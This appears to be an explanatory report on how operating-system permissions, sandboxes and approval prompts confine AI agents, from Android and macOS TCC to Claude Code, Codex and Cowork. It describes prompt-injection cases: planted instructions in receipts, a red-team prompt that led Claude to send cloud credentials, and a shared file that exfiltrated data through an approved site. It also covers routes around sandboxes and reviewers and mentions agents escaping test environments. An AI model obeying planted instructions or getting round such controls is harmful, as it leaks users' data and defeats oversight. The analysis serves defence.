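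To find out how far this could replace standing permissions, the researchers examined 100 popular Android apps from November 2011. Of 143 uses of sensitive resources, 62% directly followed a user action, and 91 of the apps needed no other kind of access for their intended functions. Some of the rest could have worked with scheduled access, such as a backup every 12 hours. Only five apps needed permanent access, for example to respond to incoming text messages.

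The design also matched what people wanted. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app should not be able to use their location, take a photo or send a text message until they pressed the relevant button.

A person can tap a button that grants access without meaning to grant it. Roesner and colleagues noted that a malicious game could use location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe. The system would correctly detect that a person had pressed one, but the person would have meant to play the game.

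Android adopted part of this approach. Mayrhofer and his co-authors recommend pickers over broad permissions wherever possible, and give the example of a contacts picker that shares one contact with an app instead of the whole address book. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for resources that apps use mostly in response to the user, but recommends distinct authorisation for background use.

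### Ana's agent as a phone app

Suppose Ana's receipts agent is an ordinary Android app. Its separate user ID is an improvement over the desktop because Android can distinguish the agent from Ana and her other apps. Android can deny the agent access to her contacts and revoke a permission without affecting anything else. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in a receipt to copy her bank app's files, Android will block the attempt.

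The permissions that give an app access to things outside its compartment suit agents less well. A shopping app's features are fixed, so its developer can list the few permissions they need. The developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know whether Ana will ask it to add up receipts, move a dentist's appointment or text her brother. The manifest therefore has to list almost every permission, and no longer limits the agent much. On an iPhone, the purpose string has to be similarly broad. The developer can write that the agent uses contacts to help with Ana's tasks, but not that it needs them today to find her accountant's address.

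Agents also change when permission prompts appear. Android's guidelines say developers should wait to request a permission until the user starts something that needs it, so that the reason is obvious. But Ana only types her request, and the agent might need her contacts twenty steps later, when her phone is in her pocket.

At that point the agent may be unable to ask. According to Android's *Runtime permissions*, only an activity, the part of an app that has a screen, can request a permission. Services, which do an app's background work, cannot request one directly. Android made this rule so that people would not see requests out of context. Mayrhofer and his co-authors cite research showing that people unlock their phones about 50 times a day, for between 10 and 250 seconds each time. An agent that works for an hour would have to stop and wait until Ana next unlocked her phone, or request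 everything it might need at the start, which is close to the old installation list.

If Ana lets the agent read her contacts to find the accountant, the grant also covers next week's task and any task an attacker hides in a web page. Wijesekera's participants often gave different answers about the same app and permission, even though most apps do a few predictable things. An agent does many unrelated things under one name, so an earlier answer is likely to be an even worse guide to later ones. The automatic reset won't help if she uses the agent every week.

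"Only this time" comes closer to a permission for one task, but Android ties it to the app being in use. The permission can end halfway through a long task, or continue into the next one if the agent keeps a notification on the screen. Refusals also carry over between tasks. If Ana refuses access to her contacts during two tasks that don't need them, Android won't show the dialog during a third task that does.

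An agent could explain its requests better than an ordinary app. Before Android's dialog appears, it could display a message saying that it needs contacts to find the accountant's address. Because the agent can write this during the task, the message can be much more specific than a purpose string. But an agent that has followed a malicious instruction can write an equally specific false explanation, and people in Cao's study refused requests with explanations about half as often as requests without them.

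Simulated taps cause a more basic problem. Mayrhofer and his co-authors list apps that read other apps' screens or inject input into them as threats. An agent that automates the screen, for example through Android's accessibility services, does both at the user's request. If it presses a trusted camera button or selects a file in a picker, the system may treat the choice as Ana's although she never made it.

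The system could reject simulated taps on such buttons, as the prototype did. Ana would then have to press each one herself before the agent could finish the job. If the system accepts simulated taps, the agent can work alone, but a tap no longer shows that a person intended it.

Pickers still work for the parts of a task that Ana can decide at the start. She could select the accountant from her contacts, and the agent would never need the rest of the address book. Picking the receipts is harder, because finding them is part of the agent's job.

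## macOS privacy permissions (TCC), 2012 to 2026

Phone makers confined every app from the start and only had to decide when to make exceptions. On the Mac, Apple had to add restrictions to programs that had always run with the user's full access, and people relied on being able to open any file with any program. Apple kept the existing file permission check and added a second check, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), for a list of sensitive resources.

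TCC first appeared in Mountain Lion in 2012, when it covered little more than the address book. ManageEngine's *Privacy Preferences Policy Control* dates the larger change to Mojave in 2018, which let users allow or refuse one app's requests for another's data. Catalina extended these controls in 2019 to screen recording, keyboard monitoring, and the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. By early 2025, The Eclectic Light Company's overview *Why all this privacy protection?* listed 29 protected locations, kinds of data, devices and features.

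A user's consent originally lasted until they withdrew it. In 2024, macOS Sequoia began periodically reminding users that they had let an app record the screen. Many users complained, and MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that Apple made the reminders less frequent in the next update.

### How TCC reaches a decision

Suppose Ana's agent is a command-line program that she starts in Terminal, the Mac's app for typing commands. The agent tries to list the files in her Downloads folder. The ordinary file check allows this because Ana owns the folder, but TCC protects Downloads, so a background program called tccd must also approve the request. The Eclectic Light Company and Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a set of engineering notes for an agent called Entrabot, describe the parts of this process.

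1. macOS identifies the protected service, which is TCC's word for each thing on the list. This one is called SystemPolicyDownloadsFolder.
2. macOS works out which app is responsible. The agent has no window in which to ask Ana anything, so macOS follows the chain of programs that started it back to Terminal.
3. macOS checks the responsible app's code identity, which includes its identifier and the digital signature of its developer. Another program can't pass as Terminal just by using its name.
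4. tccd looks for an earlier answer in its databases. One belongs to Ana's account and the other to the whole Mac.
5. If tccd finds no answer, macOS displays a dialog, and Ana allows or refuses the access.
6. tccd stores her answer under the service and the code identity. It applies the same answer to later requests, and Ana can change it in System Settings.

The resulting grant amounts to "Terminal may use the Downloads folder".

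As Apple intended, this process stops unknown apps from taking private data without permission. If Ana installs a free photo editor that tries to copy her address book, she sees a dialog and can refuse. A program that tries to record the screen without permission gets a picture of the desktop background with no windows on it, as a developer showed in *Issue: Plain Executables Do Not Appear*, a report on Apple's developer forum. macOS 27 goes further when an app tries to read the stored data of another developer's app. According to Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the system now refuses without showing a dialog that the user could approve by mistake.

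TCC protects the same list of locations for every user. Neither Ana nor a hostile program can take her Documents folder off the list, but Ana can't add anything to it either. Developer tools often keep cloud credentials in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and that folder isn't on the list. Ana's agent could read a credentials file there without triggering a dialog, although that file would probably do more damage than any other in her account if it leaked.

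### The file picker as consent

macOS doesn't display a consent dialog every time an app opens a document. When Ana chooses a file in the standard Open or Save window, macOS treats her choice as permission for that file, much like the user-driven access control that Roesner and her co-authors proposed. The Eclectic Light Company calls this "intent" and distinguishes it from the "consent" that a user gives in a dialog.

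The site's example of a program that can't rely on intent is a search tool. It may need to look through every file in the Documents folder, and users won't select them one by one, so macOS asks for consent to access the whole folder. An agent looking for last month's receipts may also need to search the whole folder.

### Four permissions that agents use

Four of TCC's permissions matter most for agents.

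| Permission | What it lets an agent do | What a grant includes |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Click, type and operate apps as the user would | Every app, before macOS 27.3 |
| Screen Recording | Take screenshots that show open windows | Every window, whatever is in it |
| Automation | Send commands to another app and receive its data | Everything the other app will do on command |
| Full Disk Access | Open files in the protected locations, including stored email, messages and browsing history | Changing files as well as reading them |

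OpenClaw, one of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, checks for three screen automation permissions: Screen Recording, Accessibility and a related permission for sending simulated input. Its documentation page *macOS permissions* explains that macOS grants these separately, so an agent may be able to take screenshots but not click or type.

The Accessibility permission is so broad because it was meant for people with disabilities. Someone who can't use a mouse may control the Mac by voice, and the voice program has to be able to press any button in any app, including apps its developer has never seen. A screen-automation agent needs the same access because it also has to work in unfamiliar apps. Programs that need much less access have to request this permission too. The developer of Maccy, a clipboard manager, says his app uses Accessibility only to simulate the keystroke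 for "paste", because macOS offers no narrower way to do it. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) collects his comment and those of many other Mac developers.

A person can do most things on a Mac with clicks and keystrokes, so an app that can control the screen gains many other powers. Apple called this permission "Device Control and Data Access" in macOS 27.2. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports Apple's description of it, which includes sending email, editing contacts, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app.

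This makes refusing the other permissions less useful. If Ana denies her agent Full Disk Access but lets it operate the Mac, it can't open Mail's stored messages directly, but it can open the Mail app and read the messages on the screen. TCC doesn't block this because Mail is allowed to read its own files. Tsai likewise notes that a program can control other apps to reach some of the data protected by Full Disk Access.

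Automation is narrower because each grant names both the app that sends the commands and the app that receives them. With permission to automate only Mail, Ana's agent could send the receipt total but couldn't click around in her other apps. However, it could also send anything else to anyone, and it couldn't operate apps that don't accept such commands.

### Terminals, interpreters and the wrong holder

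When Ana clicked "Allow" in the example above, she gave the permission to Terminal. It covers her agent, any other agent she starts there, and every script she later runs there. The agent also gets any access she gave Terminal earlier, such as access to her Documents folder for an old backup script, without a new prompt. The Eclectic Light Company says many people give Terminal Full Disk Access so that their command-line tools will work. An agent started there can then read their email and messages without triggering a dialog.

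Attributing requests to the parent app made sense when the tools did only what the user typed. A person who enters a command to copy a folder has decided on that copy, and Terminal is just where they typed it. An agent chooses its own commands, but TCC still attributes their requests to Terminal.

The same agent can also have different permissions depending on how it starts. In the developer's forum report, a screen-recording program launched from the code editor VS Code appeared in the settings as VS Code. OpenClaw's documentation describes commands that work in Terminal but fail when the agent's background service runs them, because macOS treats the two as different programs. If the service lacks permission to reach devices on the local network, macOS may report "No route to host" without displaying a prompt, and a user could easily mistake this for a broken router.

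Shared interpreters cause a related problem. Many agents, including OpenClaw, are written in JavaScript and run by a program called node. TCC may attribute a request to node, whichever script it is running. OpenClaw's developers warn that if a user grants Accessibility to node, any JavaScript package launched through the same copy of node may be able to operate the screen. They advise users to treat the permission as applying to all of node, to remove it if they granted it by accident, and to grant Accessibility to a signed app with its own identifier instead.

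That advice solves the problem of the shared holder, but it ties the grant to how developers build the app. TCC links a grant to the app's signature, identifier and location on disk. If one of them changes, macOS may treat the app as new and drop the permission. A developer who signs test versions without a proper certificate gets a new identity with every build. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a stale grant, where the switch in System Settings still appears on but applies to an older version of the app. The user has to remove the entry, add the app again and restart it.

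Code identity works as a basis for trust when the code determines what a program will do. An agent's actions depend heavily on the model and the text it reads, and neither has to be part of the signed app. If the company behind Ana's agent replaces the model on its servers, the agent may act quite differently the next morning with the same signature and grants. Yet the grants may disappear if a developer rebuilds the app without changing anything a user would notice.

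According to the forum report, a program not packaged as an app could receive permission to record the screen in macOS 26.1 but never appeared in the list where users withdraw that permission. An Apple engineer replied that he considered this a bug.

### What a TCC grant leaves out

Like an Android permission, a TCC grant is not limited to a single task. The permission Ana granted to control Mail remains after the agent has sent the total.

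A grant isn't limited to one window either, so an agent that takes a screenshot to find the "Send" button also captures the medical letter open beside it. Ana also can't exclude her bank. If she banks on the web, her account opens in the same browser the agent uses to look up an address, and TCC's permissions apply to the whole browser.

These gaps matter less for most of the apps Apple had in mind. A video-calling app with permission to record the screen normally does so when someone presses "Share". The user chooses the task and the moment, so the permission doesn't need to specify them. An agent, however, decides for itself when to look at the screen.

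### Administrators and unattended Macs in macOS 27

A company with hundreds of Macs doesn't want to rely on each employee to grant the right permissions. Its administrators can install a profile, which is a file of settings sent over the network. A profile could once grant Accessibility permission to a particular program without involving the user. Apple marked this ability for removal in macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27. Ntiva's *macOS 27 Golden Gate launches September 14th 2026* gives the launch date of macOS 27.

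Apple's pre-release documentation, *WWDC26 app management updates*, describes the replacement. Administrators list the permissions an app should have, including Accessibility, the camera, the microphone and location. When the user first opens the app, macOS displays one prompt for all of them, with the organisation's name and its reason for asking. "Allow" is the default button. If the user chooses "Not Now", macOS asks about each permission separately.

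Apple says it wants to spare people a series of prompts at inconvenient moments, and one prompt probably gets more attention than eight. But by combining the prompts, Apple also asks people to accept a whole list of permissions before they have used the app, as Android did until 2015.

The larger change is that a person now has to agree. An administrator can no longer set up screen automation entirely remotely on a Mac with nobody at the screen, such as a small machine that runs an agent day and night or a rack of Macs that test software. Screen automation also needs Screen Recording permission, which a profile could already deny but not grant, according to Kandji's *Learn about Transparency, Consent, and Control in macOS*.

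Somebody can still connect to the Mac once, approve the prompts and leave the agent running with those permissions. This is manageable for one machine but a lot of work for a thousand. It also fails for programs that have no user interface. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's forum, developers of background monitoring software reported that they could not get Accessibility by the new method in a pre-release version, because it required a person to open an app. Full Disk Access from an administrator's profile still worked in the same tests. If the final release works the same way, a company will be able to let a background program read every file on a Mac without anyone approving it there, but will still need a person at the Mac before the program can press a button.

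Granted permissions may not last, either. Microsoft (2026) warned customers of its data-protection software that macOS 27 users can turn off the Accessibility permission even when administrators manage it. Permissions also don't help an agent when the screen is locked. OpenClaw stops any screen task when somebody locks the Mac and doesn't resume it after the next login.

The new rule benefits a company's employees because Accessibility lets a program watch and operate everything on the screen, and the person who uses the Mac now finds out before a program gets that access. On an unattended Mac, there may be no user to give the consent the rule requires.

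### Choosing folders and apps in macOS 27.3

In October 2026 Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, citing AI agents as a reason. It promised that access would be granted only "with very explicit user action" (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). Apple argued that some developers were already using the permission in ways that exposed users' files, emails and browsing history without the users fully understanding this, and that more autonomous agents would make the problem worse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

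The new controls appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026) tried them and described them in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To give the app full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data with a separate red button, and enter a password.

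Apple also split the setting that lets programs control the Mac into two. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technology, while other programs that operate apps use "System & App Protection Override". Users can select which apps such a program may control, for example Mail but not Messages. They can also have macOS ask every time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Permissions granted before the update do not change, so an agent that already has full access keeps it.

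Being able to choose apps helps Ana. If her bank has a Mac app, she can now leave it off the list. But she still can't block the bank's website while allowing the browser, or allow Mail only for messages to her accountant. Tsai also wants an option for read-only access to files, which is all the agent needs for the receipts.

Ana also has to choose the apps and folders before she knows what the agent will need. Apple advises users who are unsure to contact the app's developer, but the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know either.

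At first, apps had no way to tell macOS which folders they wanted, so developers had to write instructions for users to follow in System Settings. The third beta, in early December, added Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompt also shows the user how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). A figure like 40,000 emails makes the size of the grant much clearer than a folder name does, but it doesn't show what the agent will do with the emails.

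Opinions differ on whether the warnings will help. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, thinks that people who distrust companies such as Meta or OpenAI may be more willing to try their agents if they can limit them to certain folders. He also expects experienced users to happily click through the warnings, and has some sympathy for the complaint that Siri AI, Apple's own assistant, is exempt from them. The writer John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, likes most of the new design but not the indicator. It is always on for the utilities he trusts, so he expects it to make him miss an app that is misusing its access.

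Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, objected that Apple had added more alerts when people had asked for fewer so that agents could work without "constant babysitting". He could not leave an agent to build iPhone apps unattended, even on an empty Mac with no data to protect. TCC has no setting for such a machine. It protects the same list of things whether or not the Mac holds anything private, and it needs a person to answer its prompts.

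## Containers and sandboxes, 2008 to 2026

Steinberger wanted to let an agent run unattended on a Mac that held nothing private. A container offers similar isolation without a second computer. It is a sandbox that gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, while they share the kernel with the rest of the machine. Whoever sets it up decides in advance what to put inside, so a program can run all night without anyone answering a prompt.

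### How Linux builds a container

Linux container tools, of which Docker is the best known, build a container by combining several separate kernel features.

Namespaces provide most of a container's isolation. A namespace gives its processes their own copy of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. According to the Linux man-pages, processes outside the namespace cannot see changes made to that copy. Four types of namespace matter most for agents.

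| Namespace | What the processes inside get |
|---|---|
| Mount | Their own arrangement of directories |
| Process ID | Their own list of running processes |
| Network | Their own network devices and ports |
| User | Their own numbering of users and groups |

If a mount namespace gives a process a directory tree that holds only a folder of receipts, the process cannot see Ana's tax return. Docker considers the namespace code mature because large numbers of working systems have used it since July 2008.

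Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, so one runaway program can't bring down the machine. They don't restrict which data a container can access.

Programs in a container often run as root, and an unrestricted root account could undo many of these limits. Linux therefore splits root's power into pieces called capabilities, which are unrelated to the file tokens that Hardy wanted. One capability lets a web server use a low-numbered network port, and another lets a program load new code into the kernel. Docker gives each container a short list of capabilities and withholds the rest, so root inside the container cannot mount a disk or load a kernel module. Docker can also map the container's root to an ordinary account outside, but it leaves this option off by default.

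The last component, seccomp, filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Some of the blocked calls would affect things that namespaces don't separate, such as the system clock, which every container on the machine shares. The filter has to allow open(), which almost every program needs, so it doesn't help to distinguish Ana's receipts from her other files.

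### Shared kernels and virtual machines

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a flaw in it can let a program escape its container. Docker's filter blocks one system call because of an old breakout. It also blocks three that belong to io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in io_uring to escape. More recently, Docker blocked the kernel's cryptography interface after a flaw there let programs in a container gain extra privileges. SELinux can also block that interface.

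A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest form of separation for its coding agent, but one of the harder ones to set up. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the imitated hardware so that it starts quickly. Docker itself uses microVMs for Docker Sandboxes, a product that can run coding agents.

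Other designs fall in between. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a container built with gVisor, which handles many system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel.

As Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, agents have got out of test environments.

### What the operator knows in advance

Containers became common for running server software, and the advice on securing them assumes that an operator knows what each one is for. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that developers often split an application into components, each with one well-defined function and its own container. Developers package a component's files into an image, testers check that it works, and a security team approves it. The operator then runs exactly the software that the testers checked.

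Containers of this kind are "deployed but not changed". To update one, the operator destroys it and starts another from a new image. The guidance recommends limiting each container to a list of system calls suited to its type of application and storing data outside the container, for instance in a database.

A container for a payment page may handle many customers' records, but it doesn't need the operator's own email, tax return or passwords, so the operator can leave them out.

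An agent's container can also start from a tested image, but the agent then installs packages and writes scripts that nobody has tested, because they didn't exist when the container started. A personal agent also needs the private data that a server container leaves out.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restores part of the older arrangement when it runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. A setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work, offline by default. This separates the predictable part of the job from the part the agent decides for itself. It suits programming tasks because the agent can often do all the work after setup on local files.

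### Sandboxes for coding agents

Makers of coding agents adopted sandboxes in 2025 and 2026 largely to reduce permission prompts. Claude Code originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run most commands or use the network. Users soon tired of the prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that limited the file and network access of the agent's shell commands.

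On a Mac, this sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS that applies a profile of allowed actions to a process. Seatbelt is older than the sandbox, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome and Apple's apps also rely on it. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces for a single command without administrator privileges. Neither method needs a container image or Docker.

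Suppose Ana uses Claude Code on Linux with the sandbox turned on, and the agent tries to run a script that adds up receipts. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens.

1. Claude Code, which is itself outside the sandbox, starts the script through bubblewrap.
2. The script can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. Any program that the script starts has the same limits.
3. If the script tries to change a file elsewhere, the kernel refuses.
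4. The script's network namespace has no connection to the outside. To reach a website, the script has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its traffic.
5. The proxy compares the site's name with a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. If the name is missing, Claude Code normally asks Ana.

Like SELinux's rules, these limits hold whatever the model chooses to run.

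Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, use similar methods. The main difference between their published defaults and Claude Code's is that theirs enable the sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and user namespaces |
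| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network | Only through the proxy | Off | Blocked |

Cursor requires a fairly recent Linux kernel because it depends on Landlock, which lets a process restrict its own access to files. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex also used Landlock in November 2025, along with seccomp to block the network. Codex has since moved to bubblewrap. Vaughan (2026) says in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* that Landlock remains as a fallback, and calls it lighter but less comprehensive because it doesn't create new namespaces.

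According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Ubuntu 25.04 includes the AppArmor profile that bubblewrap needs, while users of Ubuntu 24.04 may have to load it themselves. The profile helps coding agents but wasn't designed for them, and it applies to bubblewrap whether an agent or another program starts it.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use of Claude Code. The figure may not carry over to people who do other kinds of work. It is good evidence that most of the commands that used to trigger a prompt could run inside the sandbox, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

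### Gaps and exceptions

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under permission rules that Claude Code checks itself. Local MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent more tools, also run outside the sandbox. If a user sets the sandbox to block a folder, shell commands can't read it, but the built-in reading tool still can unless a separate rule forbids it. When Claude operates apps through the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.

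A developer who wants one boundary around everything can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate version of the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to do this whenever they turn off permission prompts.

Files that other programs run later are another weak point. Git, for example, can automatically run scripts called hooks in a project's .git folder. If a sandboxed agent could add a hook, the script would run with the user's full access the next time the user ran git outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Codex therefore make hooks read-only, even though the hooks are inside the project folder. Zed, a code editor, lets its agent request temporary extra privileges and give a reason, but never lets it request write access to .git.

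Some ordinary tools, including Docker and most programs that connect directly to a database, don't work in a sandbox. When a command fails for this reason, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. By default the user normally has to approve the retry, though a permission rule the user set earlier can approve it without a prompt. Administrators can forbid these retries. They can also stop Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, since otherwise it runs commands without it.

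The network list also grows as people work, because they can allow a new site for the session or permanently. In Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, the agent names the sites a command needs, and approval lasts only until that command ends, which is much shorter than any grant TCC offers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a more fixed approach used inside the company, with a list of expected destinations and approval required for unfamiliar ones.

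### A virtual machine for office work

Sandboxes that let users approve exceptions suit programmers better than other users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that an office worker shouldn't have to judge whether a cryptic command that deletes files is safe. Anthropic therefore chose a virtual machine with a fixed boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office tasks.

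In Cowork, the user selects a folder to share with the virtual machine. Code running inside the machine can see only that folder and Claude's own settings folder on the user's computer, and the user's passwords stay outside. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last two options separate writing from deleting, whereas under the Linux file check, a person who can write to a folder can normally delete files from it.

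At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork could not help the user find out why, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer.

Isolation also prevented companies from using their monitoring software, which checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, to see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs, but acknowledges that this is not the same as monitoring live.

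### What isolation leaves unsolved

A sandbox can work as designed and still contain everything an agent needs to cause harm. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment makes available. Inside the sandbox, the system does not check whether each use of these resources serves the task.

A sandbox may also allow more by default than users expect. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to only a few folders but can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name them. Ana's cloud credentials, which TCC left readable on her Mac, are also readable from the sandbox unless she names them.

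Network limits are supposed to make it less dangerous for an agent to read secrets, since an agent that can't contact an attacker has no direct way to leak them. Anthropic explains that network limits and file limits depend on each other, because an agent without network limits could send secrets out, and one without file limits could change the system to regain network access.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's safeguards inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. The company concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have reliably stopped the leak.

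Network limits can also fail because an approved site may do more than one thing. In a case outsiders reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a shared file led Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers to work. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It now treats approving a site as permission to use every function the site offers. To fix the problem, it added a second check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

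Claude Code can also hide credentials from the commands that use them. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved sites. If the agent leaks the placeholder, it is useless to an attacker. But the agent can still use the credential for anything the approved site allows.

### The receipts in a sandbox

Suppose Ana's agent runs in a sandbox where it can read her Downloads folder and write to an empty working folder. It can connect only to the model's servers and her email provider, and it has a credential for sending mail.

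This removes many of the risks of running the agent directly in her account. The agent can't open the tax return in her Documents folder, delete her receipts or send her files to an unknown server. If it writes a faulty script, only the working folder can be damaged.

But Ana's Downloads folder also contains a bank statement and a letter from her doctor. The agent might mistake the statement for a receipt and attach it to the email. The kernel allows the agent to read the statement because it is in Downloads, and the proxy allows the connection because it goes to her email provider. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it would not detect the attachment. The same permissions would let the agent send the correct total to the wrong person, or follow a hidden instruction and email the doctor's letter to an attacker.

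Ana could copy last month's receipts into a separate folder and share only that, but then she would have done much of the agent's work herself. She could also remove the agent's access to email and send the total herself. For this task, that would take one short message and is probably the safest choice, but it would make much less sense for an agent whose job is to answer her email.

When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, one of its controls checks what the agent is doing as well as where it connects. Anthropic keeps the user's real credentials for GitHub, a code-hosting site, outside the sandbox. A proxy examines each git request, confirms for example that the agent is sending changes only to the session's branch, and then adds the credential. The proxy can check this because the branch is designated from the start of the session. A similar check on Ana's email would need her accountant's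 address and a way to tell a receipt from a bank statement.

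## Coding and desktop agents that ask for approval, 2023 to 2026

Ana can tell a receipt from a bank statement at a glance, so her agent could show her the email and ask before sending it. Makers of coding and desktop agents rely heavily on approval prompts like this. The agent's runtime, the program wrapped around the model, produces the prompt without involving the operating system. If Ana clicks "Allow", the runtime takes an action that the kernel would have permitted without her approval.

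Between 2022 and 2026, agents gained file access, shells, long-term memory and add-on tools one product feature at a time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that almost none of these features came with the protection an operating system gives the same function. Approval prompts provided part of the missing protection.

### From single approvals to automatic review

At first, a coding agent typically asked before each command. Its makers then added ways to ask less often.

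An allow-list lets a user approve a group of commands in advance. The runtime compares the text of each new command with the patterns on the list and asks for approval only if none matches. These patterns can be much broader than the request that led to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a dense shell script and included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option would also have approved later "sed -i" edits to other files.

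By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed anything run by Python or node, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

Other users turned the prompts off. Claude Code has a "bypass permissions" mode, Codex has "full access", and Google's coding agent Antigravity has "Turbo". A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Alpert finds such modes unnerving but admits that she usually approves a command when an agent asks.

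The newest option is to have a second model answer the approval prompts. Codex calls this auto-review, and Claude Code calls it auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced Claude Code's version as a research preview and still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

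Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process.

1. Claude Code lets some actions through without review, including reading files, searching, and editing files in the project folder.
2. It sends the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, to the reviewing model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, or the files and web pages the agent has read.
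3. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

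Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision, and hiding what the agent has read keeps out planted instructions. Suppose a receipt tells Ana's agent to send her credentials to a stranger. The reviewer never reads the receipt, but it can see that Ana asked for something different. The same design makes some honest mistakes harder to catch. If the agent attaches a bank statement saved as scan_014.pdf, the reviewer can't see that the file isn't a receipt.

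### How people answer the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article on auto mode had put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic suspects that users approve out of habit, partly because they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The comparison is loose, since people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger.

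Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who thought the study was about coding. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

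The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. That could explain a low rate overall, but not why the rate fell as they saw more prompts. Felt's team had suspected the same kind of fatigue in phone users.

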